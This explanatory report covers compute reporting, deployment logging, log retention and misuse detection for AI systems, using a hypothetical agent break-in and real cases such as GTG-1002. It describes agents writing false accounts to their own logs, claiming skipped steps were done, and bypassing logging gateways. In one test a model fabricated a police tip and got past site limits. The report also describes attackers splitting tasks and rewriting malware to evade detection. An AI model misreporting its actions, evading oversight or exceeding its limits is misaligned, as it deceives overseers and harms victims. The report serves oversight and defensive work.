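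The difficulty is deciding which compute to count. Suppose a developer's agents generate 200 billion tokens a day while they write and test code for its next model. If they run on the 10¹¹-parameter model from the earlier example, that takes 4 × 10²² FLOP a day. If the agents also launch experiments that keep 5,000 chips busy all day at 40% utilisation, those experiments use another 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting them makes the reported figure about five times as large. A developer that wanted to stay under a cap would leave the experiments out unless the law required it to count them.

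This disclosure would do more to help officials prepare for a loss of control over AI systems than to help them catch people misusing one. It is also some way from becoming law. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the recommendations are not binding and need legislation. Californian legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. In Congress, Lau and colleagues report, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

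### Volume, identity and ageing thresholds

The main objection to compute thresholds is that who the customer is matters more than how much compute they order. A well-known developer that trains a huge model is easy to find without a report. The break-in in the payroll case used only one five-millionth of the compute set as the EU threshold. Someone who steals a finished model doesn't have to train one, so the theft never triggers a training report.

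The table applies the two training thresholds and the November 2026 rule to four imaginary customers.

| Customer | Biden's order (revoked) | EU notification | November 2026 US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll intruder with two rented chips | No | No | No |
| Chinese-owned firm renting 1,000 H100 chips in Malaysia for a month | No | No | Licence needed |
| French start-up training a model with just over 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Yes | No |
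| US developer training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU | No |

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Developers keep using more compute, so a threshold covers more and more of them. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that training requirements were doubling every six to twelve months. But developers also learn to train equally capable models with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 6 × 10²⁴ after four years, which is below both the EU and Californian thresholds.

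Egan and Heim answer that government and industry should review the threshold regularly. In June 2025, an expert report for California recommended combining compute with other criteria, such as a model's capabilities and its number of commercial users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Those criteria are harder to know in advance than compute, because a developer has to order chips before training a model, but nobody can test the model that early.

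The best argument for thresholds is that they spare small users. Egan and Heim expect most customers to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more, so few would need checks merely because they were close to it. A threshold at the level of GPT-4 would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. Without a threshold, even a student renting one chip would face the same checks as a multinational. Checking every customer can be expensive. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022.

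Thresholds make sense for detailed reports on very large projects, but they don't justify skipping identity checks on everyone else. Providers could run a light check of name, payment method and contact details for any customer who rents advanced chips, and investigate ownership fully only when an order is large or the customer looks suspicious.

### False reports, hidden customers and privacy

Providers can check a company's name against a registry, but they can't easily verify what it says the compute is for. A developer that reports its own total can also understate it. The start-up's bill would show 7.2 million chip-hours, enough for 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips ran at full speed. At the 40% utilisation assumed above, the start-up crossed the EU threshold. If it claimed 35% instead, its reported total would be about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it wouldn't have to notify anyone. A government couldn't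 tell from the bill which utilisation figure was right. It could catch a developer that reported a tenth of its true total, because the chips would have had to sit almost idle for a month for that to be true.

Providers may also report too much. If a regulator punishes missed reports but not unnecessary ones, a cautious provider will report any customer who seems slightly unusual, and officials will have to find the serious cases among those reports. Innocent customers could then lose service because of a foreign director or an unusual source of funding.

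A provider may rent 1,000 chips to a reseller that rents them on to 200 customers, and checking the reseller then reveals nothing about the people using the chips. Egan and Heim would have the provider look into such customers where relevant. The November 2026 rule also covers access through intermediaries and, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, remote access that a company uses to train or supply models for Chinese clients. If a data centre can't or won't say enough about its customers, the supplier has to treat that as a warning sign. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, advising suppliers that the government will presume they knew.

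Foreign subsidiaries raise a similar problem, because a company registered in Singapore may belong to a parent in Beijing. The new rule therefore depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. That works if the ownership records are accurate, but smugglers already use shell companies that disappear once the chips have moved on. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement to report who owns a company, due to start in January 2024, would make such shell companies easier to expose. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States.

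Reporting compute use intrudes on customers' privacy much less than reading their prompts does, because chip-hours reveal nothing about their data. But the customer file is sensitive because it contains home addresses and identity numbers, and a report on a planned training run could be valuable to a competitor. Whoever stores thousands of these files has to protect them from the same foreign hackers that the 2021 order was meant to combat.

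### What helps within hours

Threshold reports arrive too late to stop a break-in. The EU allows two weeks, the monthly chip reports can be a month behind, and the proposed US reports would have come quarterly, while the intruder in the payroll case might need only an afternoon. Officials can use these reports to learn, well before an emergency, which developers are training the largest models and whom to call there. A state would need this information if it later gained the power to order a shutdown, as the California recommendations propose.

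Identity checks can help somewhat on the day of the attack, but the provider doesn't need them to suspend the attacking machine once the shipping firm reports its address. A verified name becomes useful in the next few hours, when the man tries to open another account or the police want to find him. It also speeds up triage, because if the name belongs to a real security company, the provider can phone and ask whether it ordered a test. The provider must have checked the identity before the attack and be able to find the record quickly.

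Governments can be slow to act even with good records. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, for suspected chip smuggling, according to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues summarise. The case concerned export controls, not misuse of an AI system. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies until 23 November 2026.

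## Logging what deployed AI systems do

A verified name can help the police find the man in the payroll case, but they also need evidence of what he did. Much of that evidence is in the deployment log, a time-stamped record of the requests an AI system receives, the outputs it produces and the tools it uses. Nobody can recreate this record by running the same requests again, because a model can respond differently each time. Saul warns AWS customers that they won't have records to investigate an incident if they didn't collect them beforehand. He finds that customers lack logs of prompts and answers, histories of model versions and traces of their agents' decisions.

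### What an investigator needs

An investigator starts with the account and API key behind the request, and the time it arrived. The log should give the exact model version, since the developer may have replaced the model or changed its safeguards by the time anyone investigates. It should also contain the full prompt and output, and each safety filter's decision. A filter's score is useful even when the filter let the request through, because a score just below the blocking level means a slightly stricter setting would have stopped it.

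Records of agents need to be more detailed because much of the harm happens outside the conversation. A tool call is a model's instruction to other software, for example to run a command or open a web page. *When the AI lies to its own logs* (2026), a post on a personal blog, recommends recording the inputs, output and time of every tool call, but notes that many companies log only high-level status events. In the payroll case, such a log might show only that the task started at 14:02 and was completed at 14:12.

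The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's list of what to log also includes the sources an agent retrieved and any changes to its plugins, the add-ons that give it new tools. If an agent followed commands that an attacker hid in a web page, investigators without a copy of the page could blame the user. The log should also name the credentials the agent used on other systems, but it should not store the passwords themselves, because anyone who stole the log could use them.

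In large tasks, a main agent often splits up the work and starts sub-agents, which may start more agents. Each log entry therefore needs an identifier that links the agent to whatever started it, so that the chain can be traced back to the user's request.

The coding assistant's log of the break-in might look like this (the model version is the same throughout, so the table leaves it out):

| Time (UTC) | Agent | Started by | Login used | Event |
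|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | A | User 5512 | None | User asks for a "security test" of the payroll server. The filter scores the request 0.68 and allows it (limit 0.70) |
| 14:02:31 | B | Agent A | None | Scans the payroll server for ways in |
| 14:02:40 | C | Agent A | None | Finds a leaked password for the account "backup" |
| 14:11:40 | B | Agent A | backup | Logs in to the payroll server |
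| 14:12:02 | B | Agent A | backup | Creates an administrator account, "print2" |

Suppose the shipping firm notices "print2" and tells the coding assistant's staff. The staff search the log for that name, find agent B, and trace it to agent A and then to user 5512. They can ban him within minutes. They can tell the firm to change the password for "backup" as well as deleting "print2".

Without the "Started by" column, the staff would know that agent B broke in but not for whom. If 400 customers had agents running at 14:12, any of them could be responsible. Without the "Login used" column, they could still ban the man, but the firm might delete "print2" and leave him a working password. The man could argue that somebody else broke in if the firm's clock is ten minutes slow, because its records would put the login at 14:01:40, half a minute before he made his request.

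Some specialists also want to record the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they act. In an abstract for NIST's May 2026 workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity argued that the signs of an attack on an agent shift to this reasoning. In the payroll case, for example, it might show that the model doubted the story about a security test. But the reasoning is still text that the model produced, and it may not reflect why the model acted. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found early promise in monitoring such reasoning but called for more work. Investigators can use the reasoning for leads and rely on tool calls to establish what happened.

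### Records that people can search and trust

In August 2026, CISA published a Logging Reference Architecture, a guide to designing log systems. It helps federal agencies meet the requirements of *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget.

US federal agencies must keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. Security software can analyse searchable logs immediately, but retrievable logs must first be prepared, for example by copying them out of an archive. The previous rule required agencies to store logs for 30 months, including 12 in active storage, according to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) dropped that rule because most agencies found it unworkable or too expensive to keep so much data without a clear use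 for it.

An agency could meet every deadline in the memo and still fall short of the memo's baseline. Agencies must reach Level 3 of a four-level scale within 320 days of the guide's publication, or by the summer of 2027. Level 3 requires only three months of searchable logs. Level 4 requires six months, but the memo sets no deadline for it.

The baseline's minimum list includes who performed an operation, which network addresses they used, what data they read, changed or destroyed, and whether anyone gained extra privileges. The baseline wasn't written with AI systems in mind, and the list doesn't mention prompts or model outputs. On the payroll server, the listed records would capture the login and the new administrator account, but not the man's request to the coding assistant. The memo doesn't bind private developers, although CISA encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use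 its guide as a benchmark.

A collected log may not be useful. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports CISA's warning that entries may arrive late, lack important details, have unreliable timestamps or be kept only as summaries. Summaries are a tempting way to log the activity of agents, which can make thousands of tool calls in one task. CISA advises agencies to treat anything an AI tool produces from a log as derived data and to preserve its link to the original record.

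CISA also distinguishes searchable and retrievable records from immutable ones, which nobody can alter or delete. Immutable storage is meant for evidence, not for everything a company logs. The coding assistant's company might keep recent entries searchable, move older ones to a cheap archive, and copy the five entries about the break-in to immutable storage as soon as it recognises them.

Hashes can reveal changes to log records. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a record, and changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. If each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before, deleting an entry leaves the next one with a fingerprint that doesn't match. The person who deleted it could hide the deletion by recomputing all the later fingerprints, so the company has to regularly store the latest fingerprint somewhere that person can't reach. OMB expects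 agencies at Level 3 to hash their logs regularly.

A hash can't reveal that an entry was false from the start, so an agent must not be able to write to its own log. If the man tells agent B to describe every step as a routine backup check, and the log consists of agent B's descriptions, the hashes will protect a false account. An agent can also mislead investigators without being told to, by reporting that it finished a step it had skipped.

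A safer design puts separate software, often called a gateway, between the agent and its tools. The gateway records each tool call before passing it on, and stores the records where the agent cannot access them. But the gateway can record only what passes through it. If agent B can run code with a direct internet connection, it can reach the payroll server without leaving an entry in the log. The company should therefore compare the gateway's log with its records of network traffic. It also has to protect the log system, because an intruder who takes control of it can hide activity from the defenders and alter the evidence.

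### How long companies keep prompts

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, outputs and the results of its classifiers. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

Some customers, each approved by OpenAI, have contracts for zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. It still keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review. It can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models, with written notice, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI's dedicated service for agents isn't eligible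 for zero data retention, but customers can build agents on other OpenAI services that are.

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept the prompts and outputs of its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class, for 30 days on every platform that offered them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Customers with zero data retention could keep it only for Anthropic's earlier models. In August, OpenAI said it could serve its most advanced models safely without retaining business customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic dropped the retention requirement in September after business customers objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

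The EU's AI Act requires longer retention, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

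These duties have not started yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as toys. A general coding assistant normally isn't high-risk, so the logging duty probably wouldn't apply to the payroll case even after the rules take effect.

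| Arrangement | Records | How long |
|---|---|---|
| US federal baseline | Agencies' system and network logs | Searchable for at least six months, retrievable for at least a year |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatically recorded events | At least six months, once the duty applies |
| OpenAI API, default | Prompts, outputs and classifier results | Usually up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | No prompts or outputs, with narrow exceptions | Not kept after processing |
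| Anthropic's Mythos-class models, June to September 2026 | Prompts and outputs | 30 days, longer if flagged or legally required |

Keeping logs for thirty days may be too short. Saul advises companies to check that they keep records for at least as long as they take, on average, to detect an incident. A company that kept them only that long would still lose the records of incidents that took longer than average to detect, which are often the hardest to reconstruct by other means. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. That was a control incident during the company's own testing, so customer retention terms did not apply, but a log with a 30-day limit would have been deleted six weeks before the discovery.

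Customers object to keeping logs longer mainly because they don't want anyone else to hold their data. Storage costs don't explain such short limits. The trillion tokens a day that the developer in the earlier example generates would come to about 4 terabytes of text, or 1.5 petabytes a year. Prompts would add to that, but a company of that size can afford the disks.

### Monitoring without stored content

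Under zero data retention, OpenAI's automated checks can still examine each request during processing. OpenAI also has account details, billing records and usage statistics that contain no prompts or outputs. It could use these to spot an account whose traffic suddenly grows tenfold, or to find out who used a particular API key.

Patterns across several requests are harder to detect. Suppose the man asks on Monday how payroll servers store their backups, on Tuesday for a script that tests passwords, and on Wednesday how to create an administrator account. Each request alone could come from a student or a system administrator. A developer that has deleted Monday's prompt can't connect it with Wednesday's. It also can't search deleted prompts for a trick it later learns about from a victim or a competitor.

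OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, meant to solve the first of these problems. The content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that uses its own storage, with encryption keys the customer holds. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related requests. When they find any, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, while the customer receives the full alert and decides whether to share the content. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August 2026, and by November its API documentation listed it as an option.

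This could work well if the customer is the coding assistant's company, which can identify the man and has good reason to get rid of him. It works less well if the customer's own managers are responsible, because they would be investigating themselves. OpenAI could still cut the customer off based on the alert, but a severe hacking alert could also come from a genuine security test, and OpenAI can't check unless the customer shows it the content. These claims also come from OpenAI, which sells the product.

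OpenAI also offers to store the content in encrypted logs that no human reviews unless the law requires it. This preserves more evidence than zero data retention, though investigators might need a court order to see it.

Customers with zero data retention are responsible for making sure that their users follow OpenAI's rules. The customer's log may then be the only full record of what a user did. If the coding assistant's company doesn't keep one either, nobody can reconstruct the conversation.

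### Evidence spread across several companies

Even when every company keeps good logs, investigators have to combine them. The evidence in the payroll case is split among four companies, and each may use a different identifier for the same event.

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, draws on three workshops and 87 papers and lists fragmented logging across distributed systems among the barriers to monitoring. It cites work explaining that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of many agents at the same instant. Workshop participants also pointed out that employees may use AI systems through personal accounts, which their employer can't monitor. The report collects experts' concerns and doesn't measure how often such gaps ruin an investigation.

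NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST IR 8621, November 2026) summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to Executive Gov, a news site about government contracting, participants found that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss malicious prompts, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. They also discussed how to trace work that passes between agents. Because developers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the records a customer needs, participants called for contracts with audit rights and commitments to provide evidence.

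NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI systems, which could lead to an update of its log-management guide. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, notes that NIST has set no deadlines for this work.

Agent identifiers could make the records easier to connect. An agent would present its identifier to each website or service it uses, which would log it. Rao and colleagues report that such identifiers are not yet standardised or mature. They mention a proposal to extend OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. An agent's credential could then name the company that runs the agent, the user it acts for and the actions it may take. Saul recommends that companies assign a human owner to every service account and key that an AI system uses, so that investigators know whom to ask.

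Identifiers are most useful when nobody is trying to hide the agent. If the Philadelphia police's online form had required one, officers could have contacted Anthropic on the day of the false tip, instead of hearing from the company 81 days later. But an intruder would avoid giving an identifier or use somebody else's. In the payroll case, agent B logged in with a stolen password, so the server recorded only a login by "backup".

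That server's log is still valuable because neither the man nor the coding assistant's company wrote it. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the receiving system's log provides independent evidence. Parnes, an executive at a security vendor, has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument is sound. If the payroll server recorded the creation of "print2" and the coding assistant's log has no matching entry, either someone deleted the entry or the agent bypassed the gateway. NHI Management Group, a trade site about machine identities, recommends linking each action by an AI system to the event it causes in the receiving system. But an intruder with administrator rights can erase the server's log, so the firm should continuously copy it to a separate machine.

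### Privacy and the length of retention

People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles, and companies use them to work on confidential plans. The longer a developer keeps logs of these exchanges, the more a thief can steal, a curious employee can read or a court can demand. Removing names doesn't fully protect users. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that outsiders could identify an agent's user from timestamps and details of its activities. They also point out that companies may not be able to legally share logs containing personal data without consent, even when another company needs them for an investigation.

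But an investigator who starts on day 72 needs records. A company could reduce the conflict by keeping some fields longer than others. Suppose the coding assistant's company deletes prompts and outputs after 30 days, but keeps the account, times, chain of agents, logins and destination addresses for a year. On day 72, it could still identify the man, ban him and warn the shipping firm, but it could no longer prove that he had invented the security test.

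The company could also keep a hash of each prompt. If a customer later produced its own copy of a prompt, the hash would show whether anyone had altered the copy. Short prompts are easy to guess, so the software would have to add a secret random number to each prompt before hashing it. Otherwise somebody who obtained the hashes could try likely prompts until one matched.

Another option is to keep only flagged content for longer. Under its 30-day policy for Mythos-class models, Anthropic automatically deleted content unless its safety systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it. This protects most users, but it also deletes records of misuse that the safety systems missed, which are the old logs investigators are most likely to need. Anthropic also recorded every time its staff accessed retained content, in a log that they could not alter. Such a log can deter employees from snooping,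 but it does not reduce the amount of data a thief could steal.

Developers can also study aggregated patterns instead of individual conversations, as Anthropic does with its Clio tool. Rao and colleagues report that Clio's creators describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. For example, aggregated data could show that more people were asking for bogus security tests, but not which of them had broken into a payroll server.

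## Detecting misuse in the logs

A log helps against misuse only if somebody finds the misuse in it. In the payroll case, the man's request narrowly passed the filter. To find him afterwards, the developer has to look at the whole conversation, everything else his account has done, and other accounts that behave similarly. Investigators then have to work out which suspicious cases are real misuse. A call from the shipping firm might save them most of this work.

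### A design from 2020

Before chatbots became popular, cloud companies rented out AI models for narrow jobs, such as recognising faces or transcribing speech. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) proposed that these companies search for misuse in usage records, some of which they already kept for billing. In the proposed design, one component collects the time, network address, input and output of each request, and builds a profile of each customer's usual behaviour. Another component analyses this data and alerts staff.

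The second component can look for known warning signs. For face recognition, these include a high rate of requests, many faces in one picture and repeated searches for the same person, all of which might indicate surveillance. Some signs are more informative in combination. For example, a customer whose pictures contain both placards and crowds of faces may be monitoring a protest. To find unforeseen misuse, the component compares each customer's behaviour with their past behaviour and with that of other customers.

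Javadi and colleagues did not test the design, and they treated the warning signs as reasons to investigate, not as proof. They also expected two legal problems in the EU. A company often needs a person's explicit consent to process data about their health or politics, but it can't tell whose consent it needs until it has looked at the data. A company that searched for illegal activity might also lose the legal protection that passive hosts enjoy, so it might prefer not to look. The EU's Digital Services Act has since removed part of the second problem, because a host no longer loses its protection merely by searching voluntarily for illegal content. It is less clear whether a company that runs an AI model counts as a host.

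### From single exchanges to linked accounts

The 2020 warning signs work less well for language models because one model does thousands of jobs, and a criminal may type the same request as a security tester. Developers therefore rely on the layers of fast classifiers, slower classifiers and periodic log scans that Sidhu and colleagues describe. The slower classifiers can use more computation because no user is waiting for them, and the scans can find problems that the real-time checks miss.

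Scanning old logs can't prevent a fast attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransom, who in one case went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A nightly scan would probably have found them too late, and the payroll break-in took only ten minutes.

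One exchange often contains too little evidence, so developers also combine evidence from all of an account's exchanges. The man's request for a security test was plausible by itself, but a classifier that also examines what his agents did next has much more evidence to use.

A sudden change in behaviour can also reveal a stolen account. One of the suspected ShinyHunters criminals used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Such a key is linked to an honest business's name and payment record, so the developer has to notice a change in how the key is used.

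People who expect to be banned open many accounts. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Their traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

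Anthropic therefore searches the metadata for links between accounts and tries to trace them to one organisation, so that it can act against all of them together. But accounts that share a proxy service, which passes on traffic and hides its origin, may have different owners. Some of the accounts in the second pool also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same proxy services.

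### Why most alarms are false

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than in the search for training runs, because harmful exchanges are much rarer. Suppose a developer handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter flags 95% of the harmful exchanges (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

Correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False flags: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

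Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. The developer then sends every flagged exchange to a second filter, with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%. If the two filters make their errors independently, the result is:

Correct flags: 95 × 0.90 ≈ 86

False flags: 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000

Share of flags that are correct: 86 ÷ 1,086 ≈ 8%

This is a large improvement, but reviewers still receive 11 or 12 innocent exchanges for every harmful one, and the filters together miss about 14 harmful exchanges a day.

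The assumption that the filters' errors are independent is also optimistic. If the first filter flags a legitimate security test as an attack, the second probably will too. If the second filter wrongly flags 20% of the harmless exchanges it receives, instead of 1%, reviewers will face 20,000 false alarms a day.

The table shows the staffing this requires, assuming a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag and six hours a day on flags, which is enough for 36 flags a day. The last row uses a stricter second filter, with 50% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate.

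| Filters | Correct flags per day | False flags per day | Share correct | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter only | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 2,780 |
| Both, independent errors | 86 | 1,000 | 8% | 30 |
| Both, related errors | 86 | 20,000 | 0.4% | 558 |
| Both, stricter second filter | 48 | 10 | 83% | 2 |

A developer that automatically banned everyone flagged by both filters could ban 1,000 innocent customers a day, even if the filters' errors were independent. With the stricter filter, it would ban about ten but miss more than half of the harmful exchanges. A sensible developer would set different score thresholds for different responses, because an honest user can rephrase a refused request, but a business that loses its account may have to stop work. A low score might trigger a second check, a higher one a refusal, and only a very high one an automatic suspension, with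 a quick way to appeal.

Counting flags by account helps a great deal. Suppose 5 million accounts each send 20 exchanges a day, and the 100 harmful exchanges all come from five of those accounts, 20 from each. If the developer investigates only accounts with at least three flags in a day, the first filter alone will almost certainly catch all five. About six innocent accounts will also reach three flags by chance, so nearly half the alarms will be correct.

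In practice, false alarms also cluster on particular accounts. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a security tester who sets off the filter all day, the developer has another 500 innocent accounts to investigate. An attacker who spreads the 100 exchanges over 100 accounts will never reach three flags on any of them.

### Published error rates and costs

Developers publish few error rates for the classifiers they use. Anthropic has published some for its "constitutional classifiers", which screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In tests described in early 2025, the classifiers cut the success rate of artificial attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. With the classifiers, the share of ordinary traffic that the model refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and inference took 23.7% more compute.

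In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer version that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It ran a classifier that needed little compute on every exchange and a more compute-intensive one only on suspicious exchanges. With this and other changes, it used one-fortieth as much compute as a single classifier that checked every exchange in full.

Even a rate of 0.05% would mean 50,000 refusals a day at the imaginary developer, nearly all of them mistaken. The recall figures are harder to interpret, because Anthropic measured them on artificial attacks. No developer knows what share of real misuse its classifiers miss, because measuring that share would require finding the missed cases some other way.

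### How a tip narrows the search

A report from a victim can help investigators narrow their search. Suppose the shipping firm reports that a break-in occurred at 14:12 but can't say which account was responsible. If 400 customers had agents running at that time, investigators have 400 suspects instead of millions. If each of those customers had made one request, a flag from the first filter would be correct about 70% of the time, compared with 0.1% for all traffic.

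The developer could also lower the filter's limit for those 400 customers alone. A limit of 0.65 would catch the man's request, which scored 0.68, without flooding the reviewers with alarms from the other customers.

But victims can report only the attacks they notice, and AI may help attackers stay hidden. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group with links to Russian state espionage whose AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. If attackers can evade security software this way, fewer victims will send tips, and developers will have to find more of the attackers in their own logs.

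Investigators also have to judge who is behind an attack. They used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded group. Anthropic no longer considers that sign reliable, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that once required a skilled team.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it named GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. This was misuse, because people chose the targets and directed the attack. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude, Anthropic's model, that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, essentially the same story the man told in the payroll case.

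The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People decided when to move from exploring a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while its human supervisor worked for two to ten minutes.

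Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

The group exposed itself by keeping up the attack for so long. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person typing. The model took in far more data than it put out as text, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. A developer could notice both clues from the number and size of the requests, without reading the prompts.

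During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities. It also told industry partners, and it published its findings on 13 November. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for hacking and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long Anthropic took to detect it. The ten days cover only the investigation. The company also did not name the victims or say which authorities it had told.

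Some security researchers doubted parts of the account. Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can search for. Dan Tentler found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much cooperation from a model that often frustrated honest users. Anthropic corrected its announcement, which had first claimed thousands of requests per second.

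Beaumont's criticism is more serious, because without such traces other companies can't check the story or look for the same group on their own networks. The 80–90% estimate is also less informative than it sounds, because it is based on the pace and volume of activity. A thousand routine scans can therefore outweigh one human decision about whom to attack.

### What developers' threat reports can show

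The GTG-1002 account is part of a series of threat reports in which Anthropic describes misuse it has found and stopped. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) covered a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and ransomware that a criminal with only basic coding skills had made with AI and put up for sale. The September 2026 report covered seven kinds of harm and partly answered Beaumont's criticism. For a network of fake dating apps, for example, it listed web domains and a network address that other companies could look up. OpenAI publishes similar reports.

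These reports are useful for learning how criminals use AI, but not for estimating how often they do. Anthropic says it picks the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Its broader study covers 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of those accounts, or about 560, used AI to write malware or other tools for attacks. But this study also includes only people whom Anthropic caught. If its classifiers are better at recognising malware than fraudulent emails, malware will be more common among the banned accounts than among criminals overall.

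### Harmful tasks in innocent-looking pieces

In the GTG-1002 campaign, each task looked legitimate on its own, so a filter that judges one request at a time may work as designed and still miss the attack.

However, weak evidence can add up. Suppose one session in a million is an attack, and an attacker is three times as likely as an honest user to make each request in a series. After one such request, the chance that the session is an attack is about three in a million. If each request adds independent evidence, ten of them multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which raises the chance to about 6%. Thirteen raise it to about 61%.

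Each further request rarely adds that much evidence of misuse, because honest security tests follow a similar sequence. A tester who has scanned a server can be expected to check its passwords too. Investigators have to look for facts that distinguish a legitimate test from an attack, such as whether the server's owner agreed to it. The developer could ask the customer to place a file containing a particular code on the server before the test starts. A tester with permission can easily arrange this, but the man in the payroll case can't do it until he has broken in.

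Attackers can also divide a task among several accounts or several developers' models. In one distillation campaign, researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu used another American developer's model to solve hacking exercises and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Each developer's logs would show only part of the operation, so the two companies would have to share information to see all of it.

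### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A single harmful action is much harder to find than a campaign of thousands of requests. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, a control incident, was a single action of this kind. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide, and the model filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page.

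Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page didn't describe a suspect and that the model left the contact fields blank. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model seemed to be producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change this view.

Anthropic confirmed in its 9 October report that its model sent the tip. The 72-day figure for detection comes from dates the police gave. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

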